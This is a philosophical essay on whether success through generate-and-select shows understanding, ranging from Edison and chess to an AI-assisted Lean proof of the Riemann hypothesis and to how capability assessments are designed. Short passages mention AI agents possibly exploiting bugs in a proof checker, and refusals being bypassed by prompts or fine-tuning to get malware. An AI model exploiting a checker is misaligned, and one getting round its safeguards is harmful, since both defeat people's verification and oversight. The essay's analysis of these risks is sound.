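Thomas Edison's light bulb is probably the best-known case of invention by trial and error. The filament, the thread that glows, had to meet several requirements at once, and Simonton notes that test filaments often failed on one of them, such as durability. Edison later said he had tested 6,000 plant materials. Lewis, in *The Messy Reality Behind Thomas Edison's 'Genius'*, calls the birth of the bulb "slow, incremental, and highly contested" and credits many people with it.

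The 6,000 plants give a misleading idea of how the lamp came about, because Edison and the physicist Francis Upton worked out that it needed a high-resistance filament before they had one that lasted. Edison wanted to light whole districts from a central station, and the lamps of the time drew so much current that the copper for the cables would have cost too much. The power lost in a cable is the square of the current multiplied by the cable's resistance, so delivering the same power at ten times the voltage takes a tenth of the current and cuts the loss to a hundredth. A lamp that runs on a high voltage and a small current needs a filament with high resistance.

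Edison's team spent months on platinum and then went back to carbon, which he had tried earlier. In October 1879 a lamp with a carbonised thread filament burned for more than 13 hours. Most of the plant testing came afterwards, when the lamp already worked, and it led Edison to bamboo as a longer-lasting filament.

Simonton calls a return to an earlier idea backtracking and treats it as a sign of blind variation. But when Edison's team returned to carbon in 1879, it had better vacuum pumps than in the first trial, and carbon burns up quickly unless almost all the air is gone. Wills (2019) writes in *Thomas Edison* that Edison saw a failure as a puzzle to solve and perhaps as a new direction to try. The way a filament fails can help with the design of the next one, whereas a wrong PIN at a cash machine rules out only that PIN.

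Choosing one plant out of 6,000 supplies at most about 13 bits of information, and that information would have been of little use without the calculation of what a good filament had to do. The lamp is good evidence that Edison and Upton understood circuits, but the choice of bamboo is hardly any evidence that Edison knew why it would outlast the other plants. A person's success, like a language model's, should count as weaker evidence of understanding the more attempts it took.

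### Do chess experts propose better moves or search more?

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had chess players, some of them among the best in the world, think aloud as they chose a move. In *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978), he asked why masters find "the good moves that patzers overlook". The grandmasters chose better moves than strong amateurs did, but they didn't examine many more positions or look much further ahead. Even the best players typically examined fewer than a hundred positions before moving.

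A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. If only one is good, a player who considers three at random will include it 9% of the time. A player whose three moves include it 80% of the time is doing about nine times better than chance before comparing any of them.

Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995), in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, found that the first move players considered was usually reasonable and far better than a random legal move. Zoltán Medvegy and colleagues later studied 34 players, including grandmasters, and found that move quality fell from a player's first suggestion to the second and third.

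Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) repeated that study in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, with 92 players whose average rating was below 2,000, roughly the level of a strong club player. The players had 15 seconds to pick a move, 45 seconds to add others and four minutes to choose the best. They came up with 2.2 moves on average, and their first moves were not clearly better than their later ones.

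Raab and colleagues conclude that these players relied on their first idea, but the players kept it as their final choice only 37.3% of the time, less than the 50% expected from tossing a coin between two moves. The researchers had also predicted that stronger players would suggest fewer moves, but the stronger players in this group suggested more. In two of the four positions, their moves were also better.

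van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, tried to measure the two separately. They used a simpler game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of four squares by nine. For each player, they fitted a computer model that scores positions by their features, such as three pieces in a row, and looks ahead along the most promising lines. It also overlooks some features at random, as people do.

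Thirty people played over five sessions and improved by 90 Elo points, enough to score about 63% against their earlier selves. According to the model, 36 of those points came from looking further ahead and 46 from overlooking less, with no improvement in how players weighed the features they did notice. A group of 1,000 people who played a version of the game on their phones also got better at weighing features, but they had started out worse at it.

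The 46 points are hard to attribute to either better candidates or more search, because a player who overlooks a row of three may never think of the winning move, or may think of it and misjudge it. Gobet and Waters (2023), in *Searching for answers*, place the study in a long debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. In this game, recognising patterns seems to help players look ahead. Better players reproduced the important features of a position from memory more accurately, and van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that seeing those features clearly lets a player evaluate more positions in the same time.

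Players given 20 seconds per move instead of 5 looked further ahead but played no better, apparently because they overlooked more. All these figures depend on the model fairly describing how people think. It predicted the exact move about 41% of the time, which is good for such a game but leaves room for other explanations.

These experiments weaken the comparison between people and a model that writes thousands of programs. For the careless and lucky solvers in the earlier calculation, a success within three attempts favours understanding by about 290 to 1, while one within 8,000 attempts is almost no evidence. Chess players also generate and select, but from so few moves that a good choice is still strong evidence of understanding.

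The comparison has a weakness, because players who think aloud can report only the moves they notice themselves considering. If the brain first discards hundreds of others, players consider more moves than they report. Strong players' play worsens surprisingly little when they have only seconds per move, which leaves little time for deliberate search but doesn't rule out a fast unconscious one. But that search would still happen inside the player, so a good move would still be evidence about the player as a whole.

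### Is exhaustive trial creative?

Some philosophers think a result can fail to be creative because of how a person arrived at it. Berys Gaut, for example, holds that creativity requires a kind of flair, which excludes both pure accident and mechanically trying every option. On this view, a thief who opens a safe by trying every combination in order has not been creative, however valuable the contents.

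Simonton's formula leads to the opposite conclusion. Suppose there are 1,000 combinations and the thief knows only that one of them works. For the right combination, p and v are both about 0.001 and u is 1, so its creativity score is 0.998, close to the maximum. The score rises with the number of combinations.

Gaut's verdict is more plausible. The formula uses the thief's ignorance as a measure of surprise, but nobody is surprised to learn that the combination was 614. The thief learns which combination works and has nothing to rethink. Simonton makes a similar point about random numbers. Ten nines in a row are as improbable as any other sequence of ten digits, but only the nines would make people suspect that the generator was faulty.

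Exhaustive trial also differs in principle from other searches, because a search that covers every option will succeed whatever order it tries them in. Good judgement about what to try can save time but can't affect whether it succeeds. When a search covers only some of the options, success depends on which ones. Greenblatt's 8,000 programs were far from exhaustive, since there are about 10⁵⁹³ ways to type 300 characters. Gaut's objection to exhaustive trial therefore doesn't apply to them, though that alone doesn't make them creative.

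Exhaustive trial can also be part of a creative success. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Finding a finite list of cases that covers every possible map was difficult and took a great deal of creativity, but a computer checked the nearly 2,000 cases mechanically, one by one.

A lack of creativity also doesn't imply a lack of understanding. A person trying every combination on a safe may be a locksmith who has forgotten the number but knows exactly how the right one releases the bolt. An observer couldn't learn this from watching the search, but could find out by asking what would happen if one of the lock's wheels were missing.

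## Who or what deserves the credit

Most successes through generate-and-select have several contributors, and philosophers have proposed different rules for deciding who or what deserves the credit. To compare these rules, suppose a language model writes 1,000 attempted proofs of a lemma, a small theorem that helps to prove a larger one, and the proof checker Lean accepts only one. A mathematician sees that Lean accepted a proof and uses the lemma in a paper without reading the proof.

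### Success that comes from skill

The American philosopher Ernest Sosa compares believing something with shooting at a target. He calls an archer's shot accurate if it hits, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of the skill. Suppose a good archer shoots well, a gust of wind blows the arrow off course, and another blows it back into the bull's-eye. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because the arrow needed a lucky gust to hit. Sosa holds that people likewise know something when they are right because of their own competence.

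The model's 999 failures don't rule out an apt success. A very good baseball batter fails about seven times in ten, and each hit still shows skill, because most people would hardly ever hit a professional's pitch. Random typing would never produce a page-long proof, so even 1 success in 1,000 takes a good deal of skill. It is less clear what the model is skilled at. It may have worked out why the lemma holds and slipped on the details 999 times, or tried standard tricks until one happened to fit.

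In 2011 Sosa extended the example to a hunter, who has to choose which shots to take as well as shoot straight. A hunter who fires at everything may make a fine shot that was foolish to attempt. The model in the lemma case is like this hunter, because it submits all 1,000 proofs and leaves Lean to check which are valid. On Sosa's account, it could earn credit for the proof but not for judging that the proof was right. A model that threw out 999 drafts by itself and submitted the valid one could earn credit for both the proof and the judgment.

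### Credit and other people's help

Under John Greco's 2003 credit theory, people know something when their own abilities are an important part of the explanation for why they got it right. Investigators judge importance in much the same way when they name the cause of a fire. A fire needs both oxygen and a spark, but they name the spark because oxygen is nearly always present. If the fire started in a chamber that engineers keep free of oxygen, they would name the leak that let the oxygen in.

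Under Greco's rule, who or what gets credit for proving the lemma depends on the surroundings. Lean is free to download, so if one model proves the lemma and nine others fail, the model explains the success. If ten teams run the same model and only one has a checker, the checker explains that team's success. The model's grasp of the lemma is the same in both cases, since understanding can't depend on what other teams have. Greco's rule is therefore a poor guide to understanding, though it may be a sensible way to award prizes.

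Jennifer Lackey raised a different objection in 2007. In her example, Morris gets off a train in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passer-by knows the city well and gives perfect directions. Morris now knows where the tower is, but the passer-by seems to deserve nearly all the credit for his being right. Lackey argued that if picking a plausible-looking stranger is enough to earn Morris credit, then people who are right only by luck will earn it too. If it isn't enough, then people know many things for which they deserve no credit.

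The mathematician in the lemma case is in the same position as Morris. Lean's check of the proof is an excellent reason to believe the lemma, and the mathematician's main contribution was to rely on that check.

Greco answered that people can share credit, as footballers do. In his example, Ted receives a brilliant pass with the goalkeeper already on the ground and taps the ball into the net. The player who passed deserves more credit, but Ted deserves some. If Ted had been looking the other way and the ball had gone in off his head, he would deserve none. This seems a fair answer for Morris, who had some sense of whom to ask and wouldn't have asked a toddler. It also suits generate-and-select, which usually involves at least two parties.

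But Morris can learn the tower's location entirely from a stranger, whereas the mathematician can't come to understand why the lemma holds from the word "accepted". Pritchard, who gave the earlier example of the burned-down house, argued that understanding always takes some achievement of one's own, although knowledge may not. If so, Lackey's objection doesn't apply to understanding, and whoever understands the lemma deserves credit for doing so. But deserving credit for a success doesn't imply understanding it, since a batter can deserve full credit for a hit without any idea why the swing worked.

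### Block's machine

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that converses perfectly but has no skill of its own, and said it had "the intelligence of a toaster". The machine has to pass a Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with it for an hour and tries to tell whether it is a person. Its programmers go through every string of characters that could record such a conversation and keep those in which the machine's side makes sense. When the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and sends the next line.

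Block's conversation machine is a nearly pure case of generate-and-select. The generator lists strings without using any information about conversation. The programmers do all the selecting, and the machine only stores the results. Block concluded that the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

His example is a problem for any definition of understanding based on performance, including the working definition used here. If asked about a proof, the machine would explain why the proof works, say what would change under other conditions and apply the idea to new cases, as long as the questions fit within the hour. These performances must therefore be evidence of understanding rather than understanding itself.

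Good answers can still be very strong evidence of understanding, because nobody could build a machine that looks up whole conversations. If the judge chooses among only 1,000 remarks on each of 40 turns, the programmers have to prepare for 10¹²⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Anything that converses well about whatever comes up must therefore do more than look up whole conversations. A table of stored answers is feasible for a narrow test, though. Anyone could store good answers to twenty stock questions about a famous theorem, and the model in the lemma case could have taken its successful proof from a textbook.

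### The Chinese Room

John Searle's Chinese Room argument, from 1980, has a stronger conclusion, that running a program can never be enough for understanding. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the man uses the rules to match the characters by their shapes and pass back answers as good as a native speaker's. He understands none of it, and Searle argued that a computer running a program has nothing the man lacks.

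The systems reply, which Searle discussed in the same article, is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do everything in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand a word. Defenders of the reply argue that the man would then be running a second mind, which understood Chinese even though he didn't.

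*In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?* (Dennett, 2001) compared Searle's challenge to a creationist leaflet that asks whether the reader has ever heard of a building without a builder. Biologists who can't yet explain an organ don't conclude that it was designed, and Dennett thought AI researchers could be just as calm about not having built understanding yet. He also asked what neurons know about chess. Garry Kasparov understood chess very well even though his neurons knew nothing about it.

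The remark about neurons shows that a system can understand even if it is made of parts that don't understand anything, but not that any given program understands. Searle accepted that brains understand, but he thought they have causal powers that a program alone can't supply. Dennett complained that Searle never explained what those powers were.

Applied to the lemma, the systems reply is that we should consider the model and Lean together. But Lean returns only a verdict and some error messages, so any explanation of why the lemma holds has to come from the model. If the model can't explain its proofs, the combined system can tell which proof is right but still can't explain it.

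### Who wrote *Spamlet*?

Dennett was writing about authorship when he imagined Dr Frankenstein building a creature called Spakesheare, which writes a play called *Spamlet*. He said that finding out who the author is requires looking inside the creature to see where the design work happened.

If the finished play was already in Spakesheare's memory, Frankenstein wrote it and Spakesheare is a fancy word processor. If Spakesheare ran the stored text through a spell-checker first, it contributed something, but very little. Dennett imagined a library of every possible 500-page book, each a million characters long and written with a set of 100 characters, which makes 10^2,000,000 books. Picking one book from that library takes about 6.6 million bits. About a hundred million of the books differ from *Spamlet* by a single character, and picking the correct text from among them takes 27 bits.

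At the other extreme, Frankenstein gives the creature a lifetime of false memories and a strong desire to write a play. A news story prompts it to start, and it searches its memories, tries out scenes, discards most of them and revises its standards as it goes. Frankenstein couldn't have foreseen the result. Dennett held that in this case Spakesheare is the author. He thought two real programs were already close to this. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, although nobody on the IBM team that built it could have done so. David Cope's program EMI composed convincing music in the styles of Bach and Mozart, and Dennett denied that Cope had composed it.

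On this account the model wrote the proof of the lemma, unless it was repeating one from its training data. Choosing among 1,000 proofs adds at most 10 bits, so Lean's contribution is roughly comparable to the spell-checker's. Dennett recognised that counting bits can undervalue a small contribution, since a slight change sometimes sends a work in a new direction. But his rule has an advantage over Greco's because it relies on the history of the design work, which stays the same whatever other teams own. Its drawback is that outsiders often don't have that history, as with the Jacobian counterexample.

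Dennett didn't think there was any deeper fact about who the real author is. People have conventions, such as those for telling a Rubens from a picture by his studio, and they can adjust them. He closed his address by thanking some of his "co-authors", who included Darwin, Mary Shelley and Anonymous. Authorship in his sense doesn't require comprehension either, since Deep Blue authored its games without knowing that it was playing a game.

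### Replacing one part at a time

When nobody has the history, an experiment can partly substitute for it by replacing one part, keeping everything else fixed, and measuring how much the success rate changes. Zhao and colleagues did this when they kept Gemini Pro's solutions and changed only the checker.

Changing both parts, separately and together, gives more information. Suppose a team has a weak and a better version of its generator and of its selector, and gets these invented success rates:

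| | Weak selector | Better selector |
|---|---|---|
| Weak generator | 5% | 20% |
| Better generator | 30% | 80% |

Upgrading both the generator and the selector raises success by 75 points. The generator's share depends on the order of the upgrades. If the team upgrades the generator first, it gains 25 points, and the selector then adds 50. If it upgrades the selector first, it gains 15 points, and the generator then adds 60. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging each part's contribution over all the orders. The generator gets (25 + 60) ÷ 2 = 42.5 points and the selector gets (50 + 15) ÷ 2 = 32.5, which add up to 75.

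In the table, the generator alone is worth 25 points and the selector alone 15, so 35 of the 75 points appear only when the team has both. Shapley's method splits those 35 equally, but no fact about the experiment makes half of them the generator's. Reporting only the resulting shares, 42.5 for the generator and 32.5 for the selector, would suggest that the two contribute more independently than they do.

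The shares also depend on what the experimenters use as a replacement. If they remove the generator altogether, the success rate is zero whichever selector they use. There are then 80 points to divide, and the same averaging gives 55 to the generator and 25 to the selector.

The results get stranger with more parts. If the electricity supply is added to the original table, every combination without it scores zero. Averaged over the six possible orders, the supply then gets 36.7 of the 80 points for proving theorems, more than the generator (24.2) or the selector (19.2).

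A Shapley share measures how much the result depends on a part, so electricity correctly receives one. Understanding concerns how a part does its work, which the success rates don't record. A generator that memorised its answers would receive the same share as one that worked them out, if they succeeded equally often. An onlooker who sees exactly why the proof works but says nothing would receive zero. To learn whether the generator understands, experimenters have to change the problem as well as the parts.

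### Choosing among outputs in copyright law

The US Copyright Office has had to decide what a person deserves for picking from a machine's output. In the second part of its report on copyright and AI, published in January 2025, it concluded that with the systems then available, a prompt alone gives a person too little control over the output to be its author.

Revising and resubmitting a prompt doesn't make someone the author of the output, according to the US Copyright Office. It compared this to rolling dice again, since the person gets more outputs to choose from but no more control over what they contain. The Office also rejected the argument that choosing an output and adopting it as one's own should count as authorship, and compared choosing among options one doesn't control to tending a living garden. It had already applied a similar view to Jason Allen, who said he had used at least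 624 prompts to make a prize-winning picture with the image generator Midjourney. In 2023 the Office refused to register the picture unless he gave up any claim to the parts Midjourney had made, and Allen challenged the refusal in court in 2024.

A person can get copyright protection for arranging several outputs creatively, as the editor of an anthology can, but not for choosing a single output. In 2023 the U.S. Copyright Office registered the text and layout of a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, but not the individual AI images in it. In early 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, whose maker had a program regenerate many regions of one image and chose what to keep in each.

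Later rulings have dealt more with whether a machine can be an author than with whether a person becomes one by selecting. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register the copyright in a picture and named his AI system as its only author. A federal appeals court ruled in March 2025 that the author of a copyrighted work must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Because Thaler had named only the machine, the courts did not decide how much selection would make a person the author.

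Dennett would call the machine the composer, but US law may recognize no author at all, because copyright depends on control over what a work expresses. Someone could use superb judgement to pick one image out of 624 and hold no copyright in it, while someone who arranges a dozen images thoughtlessly holds copyright in the arrangement if it has a spark of originality. Copyright is therefore no better than Shapley's average as a measure of anyone's understanding.

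### A proof that nobody has read

Alpöge's release of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 showed publicly that credit for a proof can be separate from understanding it. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no version for people to read. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge first said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking and that the real length was about 60,000. Reading that many pages at twenty a day would take about eight years.

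De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. They point out that for most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. Other mathematicians could also check the proof themselves, so in principle they never had to take anyone's word for it, but nobody can check 17 million lines of code that way.

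Weatherall and Wolfson defend a related view in more general terms in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*. They call a proof correct if someone could translate it into a formal system such as Lean's. A proof has epistemic value if it is well suited to the purposes that proofs serve in mathematical practice. They argue that correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for that value.

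The mathematician David Bessis had made a more personal case in *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), seven months before the announcement. He quotes the late William Thurston, who said that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, "not theorems, by themselves". Bessis writes that one of his own best theorems was shockingly easy to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding the concepts that made it easy to state. He also complains that mathematicians created value with new concepts but could earn a living only from theorems.

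Bessis can't fairly be accused of changing the standard after machines had met it, because his April essay had already imagined an AI laboratory producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year, and asked what mathematicians would say. In *Beyond the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls rereading that passage the day before a talk in Paris on 18 November. Two days after the talk, Alpöge released the proof, which was eight times as long as the one Bessis had imagined. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, goes further than Bessis and calls what machines produce the residue of mathematical work, which the profession had mistaken for its product.

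### A checked proof is a proof

The reply is that we now know the Riemann hypothesis is true because there is a proof. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement, which addresses the risk that a formal proof establishes something other than what its author meant. Several separate checkers then accepted the proof.

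They had reason to use several checkers. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) recounts that AI models had found a series of bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check on every proof. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics, though Breitner had never seen one do so unasked. He wrote a new checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming the usual axioms of set theory. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

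No human referee offers anything comparable. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a contrasting case, a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo that appeared at about the same time. A person wrote it for other people to read, and within hours readers using AI models reported problems in it. If those problems are real, the draft fails to prove the hypothesis, even though people can share it and largely understand it.

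De Toffoli and Duede's point about taking someone's word is better, but it only partly applies. Anyone with enough computing power can run a checker on the Riemann proof without trusting Alpöge or Anthropic. This is closer to multiplying two long numbers on a calculator, which most people would count as finding out for themselves, than to following the argument. Mathematicians also trusted one another long before Lean. The classification of finite simple groups runs to more than ten thousand pages by about a hundred authors. Hardly anyone has read them all, but the difference from the Riemann proof is that somebody once understood each page.

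"Empty triumph" also underrates what people can do with a result they don't understand. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, notes that mathematicians have spent a century proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of those theorems became unconditional on the day of the proof. Rodriguez Caballero (2018), in *unintelligible proofs*, made this argument eight years earlier on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, replying to someone who thought a proof nobody understood would have little value. Some papers assume the hypothesis is true and others assume it is false, and settling the question would at least show mathematicians which of them to build on.

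Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Philosophers had a similar dispute in 1979, when Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer proof of the four-colour theorem had changed what "proof" meant, because no mathematician could survey it. Most mathematicians kept calling it a proof and wishing for a better one. That response also seems right for the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude have proved but nobody has yet explained. In a lecture quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), Tao calls what is still missing "canonicalization", which means finding the right proof of a result after the first one.

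### The machine's understanding and ours

McBurnett also quotes Buzzard, who said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." By "we" he means mathematicians. De Toffoli and Duede, Thurston and Bessis also describe what people gain from a proof, and everything they say could be true even if Claude understood the argument completely. A mathematician who died leaving a correct proof in a private notation would have understood it even if nobody else ever did. A clear textbook on the proof in 2028 would not show that Claude had understood it in 2026, since the insight might be the textbook author's.

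Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, says that mathematicians used to be both telescope and astronomer, and that AI is separating these roles. The comparison fits the human role, because an astronomer has to make sense of what an instrument finds. But telescopes understand nothing, so the comparison assumes that the AI doesn't either, and people disagree about whether that is true of Claude.

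Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, objects that the proof took months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician, and thinks current AI could not have done it alone. In effect, Marcus predicts that AI would fail a replacement test in which a single prompt took Alpöge's place. That is plausible for this proof but less safe as a general rule, since most of the results OpenAI released in October came from one prompt each, according to a Quanta Magazine report cited by Torres.

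Marcus's point also concerns credit more than understanding, since a graduate student who needs months of an adviser's guidance may still understand the finished thesis. Alpöge brought an idea that had worked in a simpler setting and steered the search towards a similar idea, while Claude did much of the work in areas of number theory that Alpöge says he hasn't mastered. Both contributions were probably indispensable, so the credit is as hard to divide as the 35 points in the table.

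A better reason for doubt is the amount of selection involved. Pagel describes such systems as running many attempts in parallel, with some agents supervising others and abandoning dead ends. Nobody has said how many attempts this proof took. Possibly no single run of Claude dealt with more than a small part of the 17 million lines. If anything grasped the whole argument, it may have been the collection of agents and their notes, which is the systems reply again. This isn't decisive, because people don't hold every line of a long proof in mind either, though they can say which ideas it depends on.

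Number theorists have a good way of testing whether someone understands a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn studied a function that shares the main symmetry of the Riemann zeta function but has zeros off the critical line. Any correct proof of the hypothesis must therefore contain a step that fails for their function, or it would prove something false. Claude would have to find that step in its own proof and explain why it fails for the Davenport-Heilbronn function. A general remark about what the function lacks wouldn't count for much, because textbooks explain that. The same test would work for a person who claimed to have understood all 60,000 pages.

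## What capability assessments should measure and report

Asking Claude which step of its proof fails for the Davenport-Heilbronn function would test whether it understands the proof. The answer wouldn't show how many runs the proof took or whether Claude could prove another theorem as hard. People who assess AI systems often measure one of these things and report it as another.

An assessment can test what a system achieves with a given budget and selector, how reliable a single attempt is, or whether the system understands the problem. Greenblatt's 50% score measures what his whole system achieved, but it provides little evidence about single attempts or understanding.

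### Two systems that pass the same test

Suppose one system has a 60% chance of success on every attempt at every problem, and another has a 5% chance.

| | 60% system | 5% system |
|---|---|---|
| Right on one attempt | 60% | 5% |
| At least one right in 10 | 99.99% | 40% |
| At least one right in 100 | over 99.99% | 99.4% |
| Five right in a row | 7.8% | 0.00003% |
| Average attempts until the first success | 1.7 | 20 |

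At k = 100 the two systems look almost identical because both pass at least 99% of the time, but the 60% system is about 250,000 times as likely as the other to get five in a row right. What happens to the wrong attempts determines which row of the table matters.

Users who can easily check answers, as they can with a proof in Lean, can throw the wrong ones away, so they should care about pass@k and the cost of each success. Suppose an attempt costs $1 on a system that succeeds 60% of the time and 4 cents on one that succeeds 5% of the time. The weaker system is the better buy, because a correct answer from it costs 80 cents on average, compared with $1.67 from the stronger one.

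Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash usually sees only one answer and can't check it, so the first-attempt rate is the figure that matters. Sampling 100 answers and choosing the most common one would help the 60% system a great deal, because there is a 97% chance that more than half would be right. It would hurt the 5% system if one wrong answer came up more often than the right one. Even with a checker that passes just 1% of wrong answers, 99% of the accepted answers from the 60% system would be right, compared with 84% from the 5% system.

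The first-attempt rate matters most in the remaining case, where a failed attempt does damage before anyone can reject it. If an agent had to make five changes to a hospital's live database, and nobody could undo a bad one, the 60% system would make all five correctly only 7.8% of the time, too rarely to be useful. To succeed 99% of the time, a system would need to be right on 99.8% of single attempts. But if a reliable checker could test changes on a copy of the database first, with up to 100 tries for each change, even the 5% system would complete all five 97% of the time.

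All these figures assume that every problem has the same chance of being solved. But a system that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest would also have a first-attempt rate of 60%. Its pass@100 would still be 60%, so extra attempts would waste money. Distinguishing these two kinds of system takes at least two runs per problem. The two runs will have different results on about 48% of the problems if each problem has a 60% chance of being solved, and on none if the system always solves the same ones.

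The rates in the table don't establish whether either system understands anything. The 5% system might understand the problems but make careless mistakes, and the 60% system might be repeating memorised solutions.

### What users can do with a model

An assessment of how much harm a system could do should consider the model together with the people using it. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, distinguishes what a model can do from what users can do with it. A model may be unable to create malware itself but still enable inexperienced programmers to create some.

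Generating many outputs and selecting one that works can turn a low success rate per attempt into a high chance of success overall. Suppose a model writes a working piece of malware once in 200 attempts on average. A user who can test each attempt on a spare computer has a 92% chance of finding one that works within 500 attempts. An assessor who saw only ten attempts, all failures, would get a misleading impression of safety.

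Sometimes the victims do the selecting. If a fraudulent email fools 5% of recipients, a sender who emails 100 people has a 99.4% chance of fooling at least one, and the failed emails cost almost nothing.

A model's low reliability gives more protection against misuse when attempts are hard to repeat. Somebody following a model's instructions for making a dangerous chemical can't try 500 versions, because each takes materials and time and risks an injury or an arrest. Assessors estimating harm should therefore report which checks a likely misuser could carry out. They should also account for safeguards around the model, such as monitoring, since 500 requests for malware are much easier to notice than one. A user who runs a copy of the model privately escapes this monitoring.

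Assessments should treat refusals with similar care. Harding and Sharadin argue that safety training mostly makes a model less likely to attempt a harmful task, without removing its ability to do it. Clever prompts can get past the refusals, and a little further training can undo them. A perfect content filter would take the ability away from the deployed system, but the model behind the filter would still have it, which matters if someone steals the model or its developer releases it.

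A low success rate can also bring great benefits. According to the forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, any rate of success at scientific breakthroughs would be transformative, and a better rate would be "mere icing on the cake". This is right only if somebody can tell which attempts are breakthroughs.

### What it takes to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin ask what it means to say that a model can do something. They begin with an obviously bad test, which is to credit the model with a capability if it solves one problem under one set of conditions. Their running example is whether Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries.

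Kevin could be right about one vase by luck, so a test needs many vases. He could also fail because the room was dark, even if he has the skill. And he could be right about every vase in the test without being able to detect forgeries. He might have memorised these vases, or be sorting them by wear in a collection where all the worn ones happen to be fakes.

A hypothetical model called UNIFORM ignores its input and picks each token at random. It has some chance of producing any text that fits in its output, including correct proofs of theorems, but nobody would say that it can prove theorems.

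One proposal is that a model has a capability if there are some conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it "tries". A model tries to do a task, in this sense, when aiming at that task is the best explanation of its output. This doesn't imply that the model has intentions. One way to test whether a model is trying is to check that its output changes when the problem changes and stays the same when only the wording changes.

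Suppose a user writes, "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model answers 57, which is correct. If the user changes 23 to 24, the model still answers 57. It was following the instruction, not adding, so the correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

This analysis gives a sensible result for generate-and-select. Paired with a selector that stops when the lock opens, UNIFORM will open any three-digit combination lock by typing random digits, given enough tries. The pair passes the test because it ends on a different number if someone resets the combination, but on the same number if someone repaints the lock. UNIFORM alone fails the test. The capability therefore belongs to the generator and selector together, although nothing in the pair understands locks.

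It is less clear whether a system like Greenblatt's shows a capability of GPT-4o or of the larger system built around it. Harding and Sharadin treat prompts and sampling methods as conditions under which one tests a model, not as parts of the model. But they add that when the machinery around a model becomes complex enough, it makes sense to speak of a new model. Greenblatt's prompts alone could count as good conditions for testing GPT-4o. But he also added a filter, a vote and a revision step, so it seems more accurate to say he built a different system with its own capability.

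They also recommend comparing models under the conditions that suit each one best, rather than giving every model the same prompt. This is fair, but it reintroduces selection. If an assessor tries fifty prompts and reports the best score, some of the winning prompt's lead will be luck. Requiring the model to "try" excludes a prompt that contains the answer, but not one that scored well by luck. The assessor should choose the prompt on one set of problems and report its score on another, as Greenblatt did with his worked examples.

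Harding and Sharadin accept that their input test can't separate two abilities that always lead to the same outputs, such as real understanding of language and mere sensitivity to which words occur together. To tell those apart, researchers may need to look inside the model.

### When failure hides knowledge

Kevin in the dark room illustrates the distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1965. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does when asked to show that knowledge. For example, people who know English perfectly well sometimes say "swimmed". This is a stronger sense of "competence" than a stable ability to get tasks right.

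Infants stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at a supported one, which suggests that the floating object surprises them. They may therefore drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, rather than because they don't know that things fall. Distinguishing knowledge from the ability to show it can also confirm that knowledge is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, and one possible reason was that their throats can't make the sounds. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

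Firestone advises removing such obstacles before comparing two minds. Greenblatt did this for GPT-4o by giving it text descriptions of the grids, though the model still failed on many puzzles.

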